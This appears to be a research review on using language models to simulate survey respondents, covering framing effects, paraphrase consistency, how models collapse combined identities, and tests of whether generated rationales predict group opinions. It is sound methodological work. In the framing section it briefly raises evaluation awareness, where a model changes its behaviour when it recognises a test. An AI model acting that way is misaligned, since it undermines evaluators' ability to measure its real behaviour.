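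Two questions can mean the same thing and still get different answers from people, so researchers have to measure which paraphrases are neutral. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) describes rewording questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, without changing their meaning. The rewording is based on evidence that neutral wording and indirect, third-person questions make people less likely to give the answer that sounds best. These versions therefore belong in the loaded half of the test, where a model may be responding as people do if its answers change.

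### Three human benchmarks

The General Social Survey asks Americans whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems. Since the 1980s, it has randomly assigned some respondents to a question about "welfare" and others to one about "assistance to the poor". In 1941, Donald Rugg published an experiment that asked some people whether the United States should "forbid" public speeches against democracy and others whether it should "allow" them.

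The best-known framing experiment is the disease problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Participants imagine that an outbreak will kill 600 people unless the country acts, and they choose between two programs. In one version, the first program saves 200 people for certain, and the second has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the other, 400 people die for certain under the first program, and the second has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die. Both versions describe the same outcomes, and every program has an expected 200 survivors.

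| Wordings | Answer compared | First wording | Second wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Assistance to the poor" / "welfare", 1984–86 | The country spends too little on it | 63–65% | 20–25% | about 40 points |
| "Allow" / "forbid" | The speeches should not be legal | 62% | 46% | 16 points |
| Lives saved / lives lost | The program with the certain outcome | 72% | 22% | 50 points |

These question pairs differ in how well they hold the facts constant. "Welfare" may make people think of cash benefits, while "assistance to the poor" could include food or medical care, so part of the gap may reflect opinions about different programs. The disease problem holds the facts more constant, though someone could read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". Forbidding a speech and not allowing it have the same result. A common explanation for why the two wordings get different answers is that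 people with weak opinions say no to both questions because each "yes" sounds like a strong commitment.

The human effects also vary with circumstances. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, had people answer a version of the disease problem while talking to a chatbot. After a few yes-or-no questions about their tastes, the framing effect was not statistically significant, with a Cohen's *h* (a measure of the difference between two proportions) of 0.205. After a demanding dialogue, in which people compared artists' fees and ratings and had to remember the details, *h* was 0.730. If choices are close to evenly split, these values correspond to gaps of about 10 and 36 percentage points. Each group had only about 45 people, so some of the difference may be noise. But a model that always predicted the textbook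 gap of 50 points would have overestimated the effect both times, so researchers should collect new human answers under the conditions they simulate.

### What early models did

Early chat models did badly on both halves of the test. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested nine models, including versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, on five response biases known from human surveys, such as the difference between "forbid" and "allow". They also changed the questions in three ways that don't affect people's answers, such as adding typing errors and swapping letters.

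The models generally did not respond to the loaded wordings as people do, and models trained on human feedback did particularly badly. Even when a model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's, they also tended to shift after harmless changes. Tjuatja and colleagues found that models with more accurate answer distributions did not necessarily show more human-like wording effects. A good match on one version of a question is therefore a poor guide to how a model will answer the other version.

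Typing errors are a limited test of paraphrase consistency because a paraphrase replaces words rather than misspelling them. *The Generation Gap* (2024) compared models' answers to 249 questions from the World Values Survey across eight versions of the prompt. The answers were inconsistent on 56.3% of the questions, but the differences were usually small. On 95.5% of the questions, more than half of the answers fell on the same option or one next to it. Without human answers to the eight versions, we can't tell how much of this inconsistency people would also show.

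### A framing effect that depends on the experiment's name

The disease problem appears in many textbooks, so a language model may have learned how participants are expected to respond. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested this possibility on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The model received either the disease problem or an invented scenario about a logistics failure that had the same structure. The instructions either named the psychological effect under study or presented the problem as a routine task.

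Bose measured the framing effect as the share of answers for the certain option when the text described gains, minus that share when the text described losses. Each share came from about 160 answers. On this measure, the effect among Tversky and Kahneman's participants was 0.50.

| Scenario | Experiment not named | Experiment named | Named, with a skeptical persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease problem | 0.020 | 0.619 | −0.319 |
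| Invented scenario | 0.019 | 0.787 | −0.456 |

When the instructions didn't name the experiment, the model almost always chose the certain option, whether the text described lives saved or lives lost. People take more risks when the text describes losses. The model didn't, although it chose the risky option so rarely that there was plenty of room for an increase. When the instructions named the experiment, the model chose the certain option in 99.4% of answers about lives saved and 37.5% of answers about lives lost.

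If the model had only been recalling published percentages, the effect should have been larger on the textbook problem than on the invented one. It was smaller, which suggests the model was using something more general than recall. It may have learned the usual pattern in framing experiments, in which people avoid risk with gains and take risks with losses, and applied it to a scenario it had never seen. However, Bose used only one scenario of each kind, so the larger effect on the invented scenario is uncertain.

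Evaluation awareness could also explain the results, since a model may change its behavior when it recognizes a test. To distinguish this from a learned script, Bose proposes giving the problem a wrong label, for example by telling the model that the disease problem is a study of anchoring, the tendency to keep estimates close to a number mentioned earlier. If the framing effect still appeared, the model would not need the right name to produce it, but if the effect disappeared, that would favor the script. Bose has not yet run this test.

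Naming an experiment doesn't always produce the expected result. Bose also tested the sunk cost effect, in which people continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it. The model showed almost no effect with or without the name, compared with about 35 points in people. The task described stopping as more cost-effective, which may have been enough to determine the model's answer. Naming a conformity experiment raised gpt-oss-120B's agreement with a group's obvious mistake from 0% to 83.3%, but two Llama models hardly changed. The framing result comes from gpt-oss-120B alone, so other models may behave differently.

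The skeptical persona was one sentence describing the participant as skeptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others. It reversed the framing effect when the instructions named the experiment. The model could have been playing someone who resists the expected result, though Bose warns that the wording may simply act as an instruction to disagree.

An opinion model built on gpt-oss-120B would probably predict almost no framing effect from an ordinary persona prompt, even where the human gap is 50 points, because the prompt doesn't identify the question as part of a framing experiment. Naming the experiment would bring the prediction closer to the human figure, but the model might then also predict a gap where people show none. Researchers could check this by giving the model two neutral paraphrases of a question and calling them a framing experiment. If the model is only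 responding to that label, it would predict an effect there too.

### Other ways to switch an effect on

Pilli and Nallur had models predict the choices of the people in their study, and one version of the prompt told the model to "be highly susceptible to cognitive biases such as Framing". A framing effect under that instruction is weak evidence that the model understands people's choices. They also report that models reproduced the increase in the effect after the demanding dialogue, and that the GPT-4 family did this better than GPT-5 and open models. The increase is more interesting because the instruction was the same after both dialogues, so it can't by itself explain a difference between them.

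In *CoBRA*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2025) built a toolkit that measures a simulated person's susceptibility to framing and adjusts the model until it reaches a chosen level. Before building it, they tried ordinary personas on four models. The same description produced different results across models, and a simulated economics professor was not reliably less susceptible than a simulated pharmacy shopkeeper, although earlier research suggests that expertise can weaken the effect.

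Their example question measures something slightly different from the disease problem. It asks which is better, a program that "will save 200 people" or one that "will result in 400 people dying". Out of 600 people, these are the same outcome, so the answer shows which description the model prefers, not whether a description makes it gamble. The toolkit could still help researchers study how groups behave when their members are easy or hard to influence. But if researchers set the effect to its human value, a match with human results can't count as a successful prediction.

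Question-order effects also have famous examples that a model may remember. In a 1997 poll, more Americans called Bill Clinton honest if they had already answered the same question about Al Gore. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) describes a test that includes a copy of this pair, with Tony Blair and Gordon Brown replacing Clinton and Gore. A model can't use remembered American percentages for the British pair. However, without a British survey from 1997, we don't know whether British respondents would have shown the same shift.

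Researchers have found in many human surveys that the share of people who say yes to one question and no to the other is nearly the same whichever question comes first, even when the order changes how many people say yes to each question. A model could satisfy this rule without resembling people at all. For example, if it always says yes to both questions, the share is zero in both orders.

### Both halves of the test on the same models

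Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, tested reworded questions and loaded texts on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They started from the observation that ordinary personas follow their party too closely. Across three model families and three American surveys, party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in human ones, and simulated opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as human ones.

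Their solution, latent-predisposition personas, makes simulated members of the same party differ from one another in stable ways. The prompt states how closely each person follows politics, how important six values are to them, and on which issues they are more liberal or conservative than people with similar general politics. The method assigns these traits at random instead of taking them from real respondents' answers. Bang and colleagues then make each simulated person's most likely answers more likely and adjust the totals to match published percentages.

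In the neutral half of the test, the simulated people were asked 14 political questions twice, with new wording the second time. Their score is the correlation between their two sets of answers, divided by the same correlation for real people who answered the original questions twice, ten days apart. A score of 1 means the simulated people were as consistent as the real ones.

| Personas | Qwen, same wording | Qwen, new wording | Gemma, new wording |
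|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods | 0.33–0.59 | 0.32–0.44 | 0.37–0.89 |
| Latent-predisposition personas | 0.95 | 0.83 | 1.01 |

The second column shows that earlier personas on Qwen were inconsistent even when the question was unchanged. Most of their inconsistency came from randomness in the answers rather than from the new wording. For latent-predisposition personas, rewording reduced consistency from 0.95 to 0.83. The comparison with people is slightly unfair to the models, because the people answered the same wording both times and might also have been less consistent with a new one.

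For the loaded half, Bang and colleagues simulated an experiment by the political scientists Daniel Hopkins and Jonathan Mummolo. People read a news-style text about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus, then rated federal spending in five areas. Each pairing of a text with a spending area gives one effect, for a total of 20, and four of these concern the text's own topic. Bang and colleagues simulated 400 people for each text and measured the effects in standard deviations of the answers from human participants who read no text.

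| | Average effect on the text's own topic | Correlation with the 20 human effects | Typical error over the 20 effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.10 | | |
| Qwen, demographic personas | 0.64 | .85 | 0.44 |
| Qwen, latent-predisposition personas | 0.39 | .84 | 0.21 |
| Gemma, demographic personas | 0.45 | .59 | 0.24 |
| Gemma, latent-predisposition personas | 0.31 | .70 | 0.15 |

Qwen's demographic personas reproduced much of the pattern of effects, but their reaction on the text's own topic was about six times too strong. The new personas reduced this overreaction in both models but did not eliminate it.

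Hopkins and Mummolo concluded that framing effects are narrow, with only limited spillover to similar issues. A program given only each text's topic could therefore correlate well with the human results by predicting a shift on that topic and none elsewhere. It is harder to predict the spillover, such as whether a text about terrorism changes opinions on policing more than opinions on health care.

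The errors should also be compared with those of a program that predicts no effect. If the human effects were exactly 0.10 on each text's own topic and zero elsewhere, this program's root-mean-square error would be √(4 × 0.10² / 20), or about 0.04. The real figure is probably higher, because the human effects vary and include noise, but it could easily be below the best simulation's 0.15. In the same simplified case, an overreaction of 0.54 on all four topics would produce an error of 0.24. Qwen's demographic personas had an error of 0.44, so either their overreaction was very uneven across topics or the texts also moved their opinions on other issues too much.

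One plausible reason for the overreaction is that, when a persona is described in only a few sentences, the news text may be the only specific information about crime in the prompt. A real person has heard about crime for years, so one more news text adds little. The smaller effects with the more detailed personas fit this explanation.

In another check that bears on reasons, Bang and colleagues stated the personas' departures from their party on only three issues, leaving out veterans' care and taxes. In Qwen's answers, opinions on those two issues were still 1.53 times as strongly correlated with other opinions as in people, compared with 1.55 times for ordinary personas. The model followed the stated positions but did not develop similarly independent views on the omitted issues.

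### What reproducing a framing effect shows

Framing effects create a problem for tests of reason-modeling because they often don't come from people's reasons. For example, a model that predicted answers only from what people think about free speech and threats to democracy would make the same prediction for the "forbid" and "allow" questions and miss the 16-point gap between them. A frequency-matcher could copy the gap from published surveys.

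Passing these old benchmarks can therefore be evidence that a model is not modeling reasons. New wordings would prevent it from copying the answer, but it could still apply a general rule about how loaded words work.

Feelings unrelated to the question are a harder case because they still affect people's answers. In human studies, people who feel sad for an unrelated reason recommend more public assistance for someone in financial trouble, and people who feel angry recommend less. A good prediction of people's answers has to account for both feelings, even though neither is a reason to help. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that sadness raised the recommended assistance in many models, as it does in people, but that anger frequently raised it too. A test of sadness alone would have missed this difference.

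The usual reply is that many frames do work through reasons, by changing which ones come to mind. The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that most people hold a mixture of considerations about an issue and answer from whichever are most prominent at the moment. A simple formula expresses this idea:

opinion = Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ

Here *v*ᵢ is how strongly consideration *i* counts for or against a policy, and *w*ᵢ is how much attention the person gives it. A frame changes *w*ᵢ, while a new fact changes *v*ᵢ. On this view, a complete reason-model should predict framing effects, because it has to represent both what people care about and what a question brings to mind.

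Combining a frame with a premise change would help test whether a model does this. Suppose someone values a spending program at +2 because it helps people in need and at −3 because it wastes money. Suppose also that the phrase "assistance to the poor" puts 80% of this person's attention on need, while "welfare" puts 60% of it on waste. Researchers could ask the question again in both wordings after stipulating that an audit had found no waste, which would change the −3 to zero.

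| | "Assistance to the poor" | "Welfare" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | +1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| No waste | +1.6 | +0.8 | 0.8 |

A model that had learned only that "welfare" is less popular would predict the same gap in both rows, while one that represented the worry about waste would predict a smaller gap in the second.

We would again need people's answers to tell which prediction is right. If many people dislike the word "welfare" because of whom they imagine receiving it, an audit wouldn't change that, and predicting an unchanged gap would be correct. Comparing groups would help, because the gap should shrink most in groups where many people worry about waste and hardly at all where few do.

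## Opinions of groups defined by two or three identities

Most of the groups compared so far are defined by a single trait, such as a party or a town, but people belong to several groups at once. Simulated respondents are most tempting for combinations of traits that surveys rarely reach. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) points out that one wave of a large American panel includes only about thirty Black Republicans. A language model can simulate a thousand at almost no cost.

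They tested whether models use both parts of such an identity. The human answers came from 15 waves of Pew's American Trends Panel, fielded between 2017 and 2021. Eight models produced 21 million answer distributions for groups with one, two or three traits, chosen from age, gender, race, income, party, religion and education. Each prompt told the model to divide 1,000 hypothetical members of a group among the answer options. Every subgroup in the Pew data had at least 20 respondents.

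### How a subgroup differs from the population

For a group *g*, the difference from the population is

*s*(*g*) = answer distribution of *g* − answer distribution of the population

On a question about worry over paying bills, people who earn $100,000 or more differed from the population as follows.

| | Worry a lot | Worry a little | Do not worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 34% | 40% | 26% |
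| Earn $100,000 or more | 12% | 43% | 45% |
| Difference | −22 | +3 | +19 |

The total variation distance is 22 points. GPT-4o-mini shifted high earners' answers in the right direction but by 55 points. On a question about job worries, it gave Hispanic respondents exactly the same answers as the population, although the real difference was 23 points.

If two identities simply add, the subgroup that has both differs from the population by the sum of the two differences:

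*s*(*A* and *B*) = *s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)

Suppose that 44% of another group worry a lot, 10 points more than the population. Addition predicts that 22% of its members who earn $100,000 or more worry a lot (34 − 22 + 10 = 22).

### The contest between one identity and both

Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested whether the models' errors for separate traits add together. A model makes some typical mistakes about Black respondents and others about Republicans. If it uses both traits when simulating Black Republicans, it should make both kinds of mistake. If it uses only one trait, its error should resemble the error for that trait alone.

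The contest for each pair and question has four steps:

1. Subtract the real distribution from the simulated one for each trait alone, which gives two errors.
2. Do the same for the subgroup with both traits.
3. Measure how closely the subgroup's error points in the same direction as each single error, and as their sum. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions.
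4. Count a win for "one identity" if the better of the two single errors is at least as close as the sum.

In this invented example, the model has almost ignored party.

| Error in percentage points | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Similarity to the error for Black Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black respondents | +10 | −10 | 0 | .99 |
| Republicans | 0 | +10 | −10 | −.41 |
| Sum of the two | +10 | 0 | −10 | .59 |
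| Black Republicans | +9 | −8 | −1 | |

One identity won 78.4% of these contests for GPT-4o-mini. That number means little by itself because "one identity" gets two chances to win, and because noise decides the result when the two single-identity errors point in nearly the same direction.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos therefore ran the contest on artificial pairs for which they knew the right answer. They measured the model's random variation by running one survey wave four times, then added this noise to errors they had constructed. When the pair's error was exactly the sum of the single errors, one identity still won 40.3% of the time. When it was a copy of the larger single error, one identity won only 84.3%. The position between these two values is

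(78.4 − 40.3) / (84.3 − 40.3) = 0.87

where 0 means true addition and 1 means true collapse onto one identity. Without this calibration, a reader might conclude that GPT-4o-mini added the identities in the other 21.6% of cases, but a model that never did so would still lose 15.7% of the contests by chance.

When Rennard and Xypolopoulos used each model's own noise for the calibration, all eight models scored between 0.83 and 0.95. The newest models did no better. One identity won 79.1% of contests for GPT-5.5 and 77.8% for Claude Sonnet 5, though both models answered only two of the 15 waves. With three identities, the full sum won 8% to 10% of contests, compared with 67.2% under true addition and 6.6% under true collapse.

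### How much weight each identity gets

A second analysis estimated how much each trait contributes, by choosing the weights α and β that best fit

pair = α × (*A* alone) + β × (*B* alone)

Weights of 1 and 1 mean full addition, while 1 and 0 mean that only *A* counts. In real subgroups, both median weights were 0.95. In the models, the two weights summed to about 1, and the larger one usually made up most of the sum.

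The human and model weights are hard to compare directly because the human weights describe how subgroups differ from the population, while the models' weights describe their errors, including errors they make about everyone. If a model overstates an answer by 20 points for the whole population and by 2 more for each of two traits, its error is 22 points for either trait alone and 24 for both together. The weights then total about 1.1, even though the model has added the effects of the two traits perfectly.

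Two checks suggest that the collapse is real anyway. The total stayed at 1.02 for pairs whose single errors pointed in clearly different directions, even though shared mistakes can explain less of the total for those pairs. The models also stayed between 0.80 and 0.95 on the scale from addition to collapse after the shared mistakes were removed from the comparison.

The fairest comparison applies the same contest to differences from the population, for both people and GPT-4o-mini.

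| | Share of contests that addition won | Highest share possible, given the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Real subgroups | 44.4% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.3% | 29.7% |

Real subgroups reached 90% of what perfect addition would have scored, and the model reached 31%.

### The identities that models neglect

The models kept the more influential trait in only 53% to 58% of collapsed cases, compared with 50% to 52% expected by chance. Collapse would do less harm if they kept that trait consistently.

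The models gave too little weight to race and religion in particular, the two traits with the largest average effects on real opinions. Across the five models with full data, race prevailed 9.5 percentage points less often than its real influence warranted, and religion 5.0 points less often. Gender, which had little effect on people's answers, prevailed 12.5 points too often. Even in a survey wave about racial issues, race prevailed 11.4 points too rarely. The underweighting mostly affected minorities. GPT-4o-mini kept "Black", "Hispanic" and "Asian" about 20 points too rarely and "White" 16 points too often.

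Party is a partial exception, since models tend to exaggerate its influence. *When Synthetic Users Fail* reports that political views explain about 10% of the real variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in simulated ones. Yet in Rennard and Xypolopoulos's data, party usually outweighed race and religion but was outweighed by age, education and income.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the neglect of race was already 10.8 points before the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and that training hardly changed it. Mistral-7B showed a similar pattern. These results are evidence against the suspicion that the neglect arises because developers train models to avoid generalizing about race and religion. Nobody outside the companies can run this check on closed models.

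Better instructions didn't help either. The following figures show how often one identity won, so higher numbers mean more collapse.

| | Ordinary prompt | Told to combine both identities | Told to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.4% | 79.5% | 79.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.7% | 83.1% | 85.5% |

Simulating one person at a time or reading the probabilities of the answer letters made little difference. Rennard and Xypolopoulos didn't test personas based on interviews or life stories, which might combine traits better than a short list does.

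### Why a pass would say little about reasons

The opinions of real subgroups are close to additive, so a program can predict them from the averages of larger groups. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos added the true survey averages for each trait, the average error for subgroups with two traits was 6.2 points, compared with 23.8 for GPT-4o-mini. The 6.2 somewhat understates the error because the subgroup's own members are part of those averages. When they used separate halves of the sample, the error was 10.6 points, which is no more than noise would explain.

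The program has an advantage over the model because it uses real answers to the same question. But it contains no information about why anyone holds an opinion, so a model could pass this test without representing reasons. Failing is more informative, because if Black Republicans share some reasons with other Black Americans and some with other Republicans, a model that represents those reasons should use both sets when the prompt mentions both traits.

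Suppose 90% of reason-modelers and 60% of frequency-matchers would pass the test. A pass would then multiply the odds in favor of reasons by 90/60, or 1.5, while a failure would multiply them by 10/40, or 0.25, which is a much larger change. These percentages are invented, but a failure will be stronger evidence than a pass whenever frequency-matchers can add together the effects of separate identities.

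A model could also fail because it recalls published tables, which would itself be frequency-matching. These tables usually break answers down by one trait, so a model that recalled the nearest one would appear to collapse. Rennard and Xypolopoulos doubt this explanation because collapse was equally common whether or not the model's predictions for the single traits were accurate.

Collapse is not the main cause of the models' inaccuracy. Adding GPT-4o-mini's predictions for single traits gave an error of 24.7 points, slightly larger than the error of its direct answer, because the single-trait predictions were already wrong. GPT-5.5's errors were 34% to 38% smaller than GPT-4o-mini's on the same questions, although it collapsed just as often. A smaller error therefore isn't evidence that a model has started to combine identities.

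### Pairs whose reasons conflict or reinforce each other

The test becomes harder to pass without reasons when researchers choose pairs for which addition should fail. For example, the Catholic Church opposes the death penalty and most Republicans favor it, so Catholic Republicans have reasons on both sides. The researchers would predict the departure from addition:

departure = share among people with both traits − (share with only *A* + share with only *B* − share with neither)

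Suppose that a survey asks about paying kidney donors, and that religious people tend to oppose payment while people with a relative on the waiting list tend to support it.

| | Oppose payment |
|---|---|
| Neither religious nor with a relative waiting | 40% |
| Religious only | 80% |
| Relative waiting only | 20% |
| Both, if the traits add | 60% |
| Both, if the rule against selling organs allows no exceptions | 80% |
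| Both, if a relative's need outweighs the rule | 20% |

To choose among the last three rows, a model needs information about how religious people weigh the rule against a relative's life. A collapsed model, which keeps only one trait, would answer 80% or 20% and could be right by luck. Researchers should therefore test the same pair of identities on other questions, where the reasons don't conflict and the opinions add.

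Adding the separate effects of two identities can also misestimate a group's opinion when both identities give people reasons for the same view. Suppose that half of religious people, and a tenth of everyone else, object to all organ sales. Half of poor people, and a tenth of everyone else, believe that paying for organs exploits the poor, and the two objections are otherwise unrelated.

| | Neither religious nor poor | Only one of the two | Both, if the traits add | Both, from the reasons |
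|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either objection is enough to oppose payment | 19% | 55% | 91% | 75% |
| People oppose payment only if they hold both objections | 1% | 5% | 9% | 25% |

In the first row, opposition is 16 points below the sum because someone who holds both objections counts as only one opponent. In the second row, it is 16 points above the sum.

This example may also help explain why real subgroups look so additive. Rennard and Xypolopoulos added the averages of all religious people and all poor people, and both averages already include people who are religious and poor. If the four groups are equally large, the 16-point departure is only 4 points by their measure. Subgroups could therefore be additive overall, as they found, even if reasons interact on particular questions.

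Searching many subgroups for interactions between traits easily produces false ones. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, criticize the common rule of reporting an interaction whenever a subgroup is further from the reference group than either trait alone would place it. In their example, a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. A Muslim woman is then 5 points from the reference group (√(3² + 4²) = 5), which counts as an interaction under this rule even though the two effects only add.

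Rahul and colleagues built 150 artificial datasets with no interactions. On average, the common rule found 66.1 false interactions among 738 subgroups, while comparing each subgroup with the additive prediction found 0.09. When answers were rounded to a rating scale, the additive comparison still gave at least one false result in 20% of datasets. The study is about how models describe people rather than what people think, but surveys use rounded scales too. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by choosing a few pairs in advance and stating a reason for each.

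### Few respondents and multilevel models

With 30 respondents, a percentage near 50 has a margin of error of about 18 points. The departure from addition combines four such percentages, which doubles the margin to about 36 points. Reducing it to 10 points would take roughly 400 people in each of the four groups. Combining Pew's waves wouldn't provide enough people, because each wave has different questions and many of the same panelists. Researchers would have to recruit extra members of the chosen subgroups.

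Small samples have made people with rare combinations of identities look especially hard to simulate. The raw error for Republican atheists was 27.7 points, but noise in the human answers accounted for about 9.9 of them. After correcting for noise, Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that rare combinations were no harder to simulate than common ones.

Statisticians usually estimate small groups with multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which Marbach (2026), in *Bounding MrP*, calls the dominant method for measuring opinion in parts of a country. The regression step combines a subgroup's own answers with a prediction from its traits. In simplified form:

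estimate = *w* × (subgroup's own average) + (1 − *w*) × (prediction from its traits), where *w* = *n* / (*n* + *k*)

Here *n* is the number of respondents, and *k* is large when subgroups tend to stay close to their predictions. If *k* is 70, the weight for 30 Black Republicans is 0.3. If 60% of them support a policy and their traits predict 48%, the estimate is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 48, or about 52%. Poststratification then averages such estimates, weighting each subgroup by its size in a larger population. Marbach notes that census tables often don't give these sizes for every combination of traits.

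Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, compared this kind of multilevel model with simulated respondents on a Korean survey of media use. With 100 respondents, the multilevel model was as accurate as raw averages from about 400. The simulated respondents showed no advantage over it that met the preregistered criteria. In a later exploratory analysis, adding their answers to the multilevel model as a predictor improved estimates for groups with no human respondents. Media habits such as YouTube use are very different from moral opinions, but the result suggests that a language model can hold some useful information about a group even when its direct predictions are worse than those of a standard statistical method.

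MRP is a demanding baseline for opinion models, but its estimates shouldn't be used as the correct answers in the sharper test. When its prediction from traits is additive, it pulls the estimate for every small subgroup toward the sum of the separate trait effects. In the example, Black Republicans were 12 points above their prediction, and the estimate kept less than 4 of those points. A model that only added group averages would therefore look better than it is. Statisticians can include terms for particular combinations of traits, but they also need enough respondents to estimate those terms.

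### New groups without new combinations

Fine-tuning might teach a model to combine identities. Suh and colleagues improved their models' predictions for unfamiliar groups by fine-tuning on the SubPOP dataset, but that result leaves open whether any of those groups combined two or more identities.

Their training data covered 22 groups, each defined by a single trait, such as "South", "Muslim" or "college graduate". They then tested a small model, Llama-2-7B, on 23 other groups, also defined by one trait each. Four were age groups, and the training data didn't cover age. The other 19 were new values of traits in the training data, such as "Midwest", "Roman Catholic" and "very liberal".

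Suh and colleagues measured how much of the avoidable error fine-tuning removed. For adults under 30, the error fell from 0.185 to 0.096, and sampling noise alone would leave 0.023. Fine-tuning therefore removed (0.185 − 0.096) / (0.185 − 0.023), or 55%, of the avoidable error. The average was 43.1% for the 23 groups not used in fine-tuning and 46.7% for the 22 that were.

This is good evidence that the model learned something that carries over to new groups. Part of the improvement came from better predictions for everyone, since the untrained model was hardly better than a uniform guess. But the fine-tuned model also distinguished between groups. After training on only two levels of education, it predicted similar answers for people with similar education across six levels, as is the case among humans.

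Many of the new groups lie between or just beyond familiar ones, as independents lie between Democrats and Republicans, so a model could predict their answers by interpolating frequencies. The improvement was smallest for people whose race was listed as "Other" (28%) and for Orthodox Christians (30%), whose places among the familiar groups are less obvious. Suh and colleagues list combinations of identities as an open question, so SubPOP can't show whether a model trained on single traits learns to use two at once.

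### Information that a model holds but hardly uses

A model whose answers collapse may still represent both identities internally. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, studied 169 subgroups with two traits, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats under 30. For each pair of subgroups, he measured how much they differed in Pew's surveys and how much Mistral-7B's internal activity differed when a prompt described them. If the model represents the groups accurately, the two measures should be correlated.

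They did so quite well in some components of the model. The correlation reached .63 for combinations of age and party, and of education and income, after correcting for the search across more than a thousand places in the model. For race and religion together it was only .21 to .32, which fits how little the models' answers reflect these traits.

The map had little effect on the answers. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed the predictions by less than 2% of their total error, or 3.9% in a version of Mistral trained to follow instructions. Robbani also copied internal activity from one group's prompt into another's to test whether the answers would move toward the first group's real opinions. The effect was clearest for race and political ideology, one of the combinations that the model mapped poorly.

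Reading opinions from the model's internal activity was more accurate than asking the model. For combinations of age and party, it reduced the error from 0.300 to 0.211. But averaging other subgroups' real answers to the same question, which uses no information about the group's identity, gave a lower error of 0.133.

Robbani found similar maps in a second family of models, but he copied activity between prompts only in Mistral-7B, which is small and old. In Rennard and Xypolopoulos's study, some models' answers changed too much with identity instead of too little. Robbani's results still limit what a failed test can show, because a model whose predictions ignore race may hold information about race that its answers don't reflect. The failure is evidence against its predictions, but not necessarily against everything it has learned. An accurate map wouldn't be enough to model a group's reasons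 either, because it records only which groups answer alike. On the original kidney question, for example, Alder and Birch would be at the same point on the map.

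## Whether a generated rationale predicts a group's other answers

If a language model has learned why people in Alder and Birch oppose paying kidney donors, it should be able to write a rationale for each town, which is a text that gives the reasons for an answer. The rationale should help a reader predict how people in that town answer other questions.

Language models can write a plausible rationale for almost any opinion, so plausibility is poor evidence that a rationale reflects the group's reasons. Measuring how much the rationale improves predictions of the group's other answers is more informative.

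### The test and its controls

The test uses two models, a writer and a predictor.

1. The researchers give the writer a description of a group and the group's answers to one question, and the writer explains why the group answers this way.
2. They remove the group's name from the text, along with anything that states its answers to other questions.
3. The predictor reads the text and predicts the group's answer distributions for a set of held-out questions.
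4. The researchers score these predictions by total variation distance.

The predictor may do well because it already has information about the group, so it must also be tested on the same predictions with less information, and with the wrong rationale. The errors in this table are invented.

| What the predictor receives | Average error |
|---|---|
| The group's label | 0.20 |
| The label and the group's answer to the original question | 0.15 |
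| The label, the answer and a rationale swapped in from another group that gave the same answer | 0.145 |
| The label, the answer and the group's own rationale | 0.14 |

The answer alone adds 0.05. The group's own rationale adds another 0.01, but the swapped rationale also adds half of that, which may just reflect information about which opinions usually go with this answer. The content specific to the group's reasons adds 0.005, or one respondent in 200. Researchers who compared the rationale only with the label would have attributed 0.06 to the rationale, twelve times what its group-specific content adds.

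The swap works best between groups that give the same answer for different reasons, as Alder and Birch do. Suppose that everyone who worries about exploitation would also ban high-interest loans to poor people, that everyone who objects to selling organs would also ban payment for organs from the dead, and that nobody else wants either ban. A predictor that draws the right conclusions from a rationale would then give these results for Alder:

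| Held-out question | True share in Alder | Predicted from Alder's rationale | Predicted from Birch's rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban high-interest loans to poor people | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Ban payment for organs from the dead | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Lower the speed limit in town | 45% | 45% | 45% |

The wrong rationale lowers the score by 40 points on each of the first two questions and does not change it on the speed limit question. If only one in 80 held-out questions related to the town's reasons, the average drop would be 0.5 points, which is the 0.005 in the invented example. The same average could mean that the rationale hardly matters or that it matters a great deal on very few questions. To tell which, researchers should state in advance which held-out questions each reason bears on, and report the results on those questions separately.

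An effect of 0.005 is also hard to detect. If the difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of 0.04 across predictions, it takes about 250 predictions to reduce the margin of error to 0.005, and about 500 to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

A rationale can also improve predictions for reasons unrelated to its argument. A paragraph about the sanctity of the body suggests that Birch is a religious town, and the predictor may then rely on general information about religious people. To check, researchers could replace the rationale with a sentence saying that Birch is religious. If the sentence improves predictions as much, the rationale was only working as a demographic label. The writer's training data may also have included the held-out results, and the rationale may hint at them, so the test should use unpublished results.

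### Where the extra information could come from

A writer that receives only a group's label and its answer has learned nothing new about the group. Let *L* be the label, *A* the answer, *R* the rationale and *Y* the group's held-out answers. If the writer has no other knowledge of the group, then

I(*R*; *Y* | *L*, *A*) = 0

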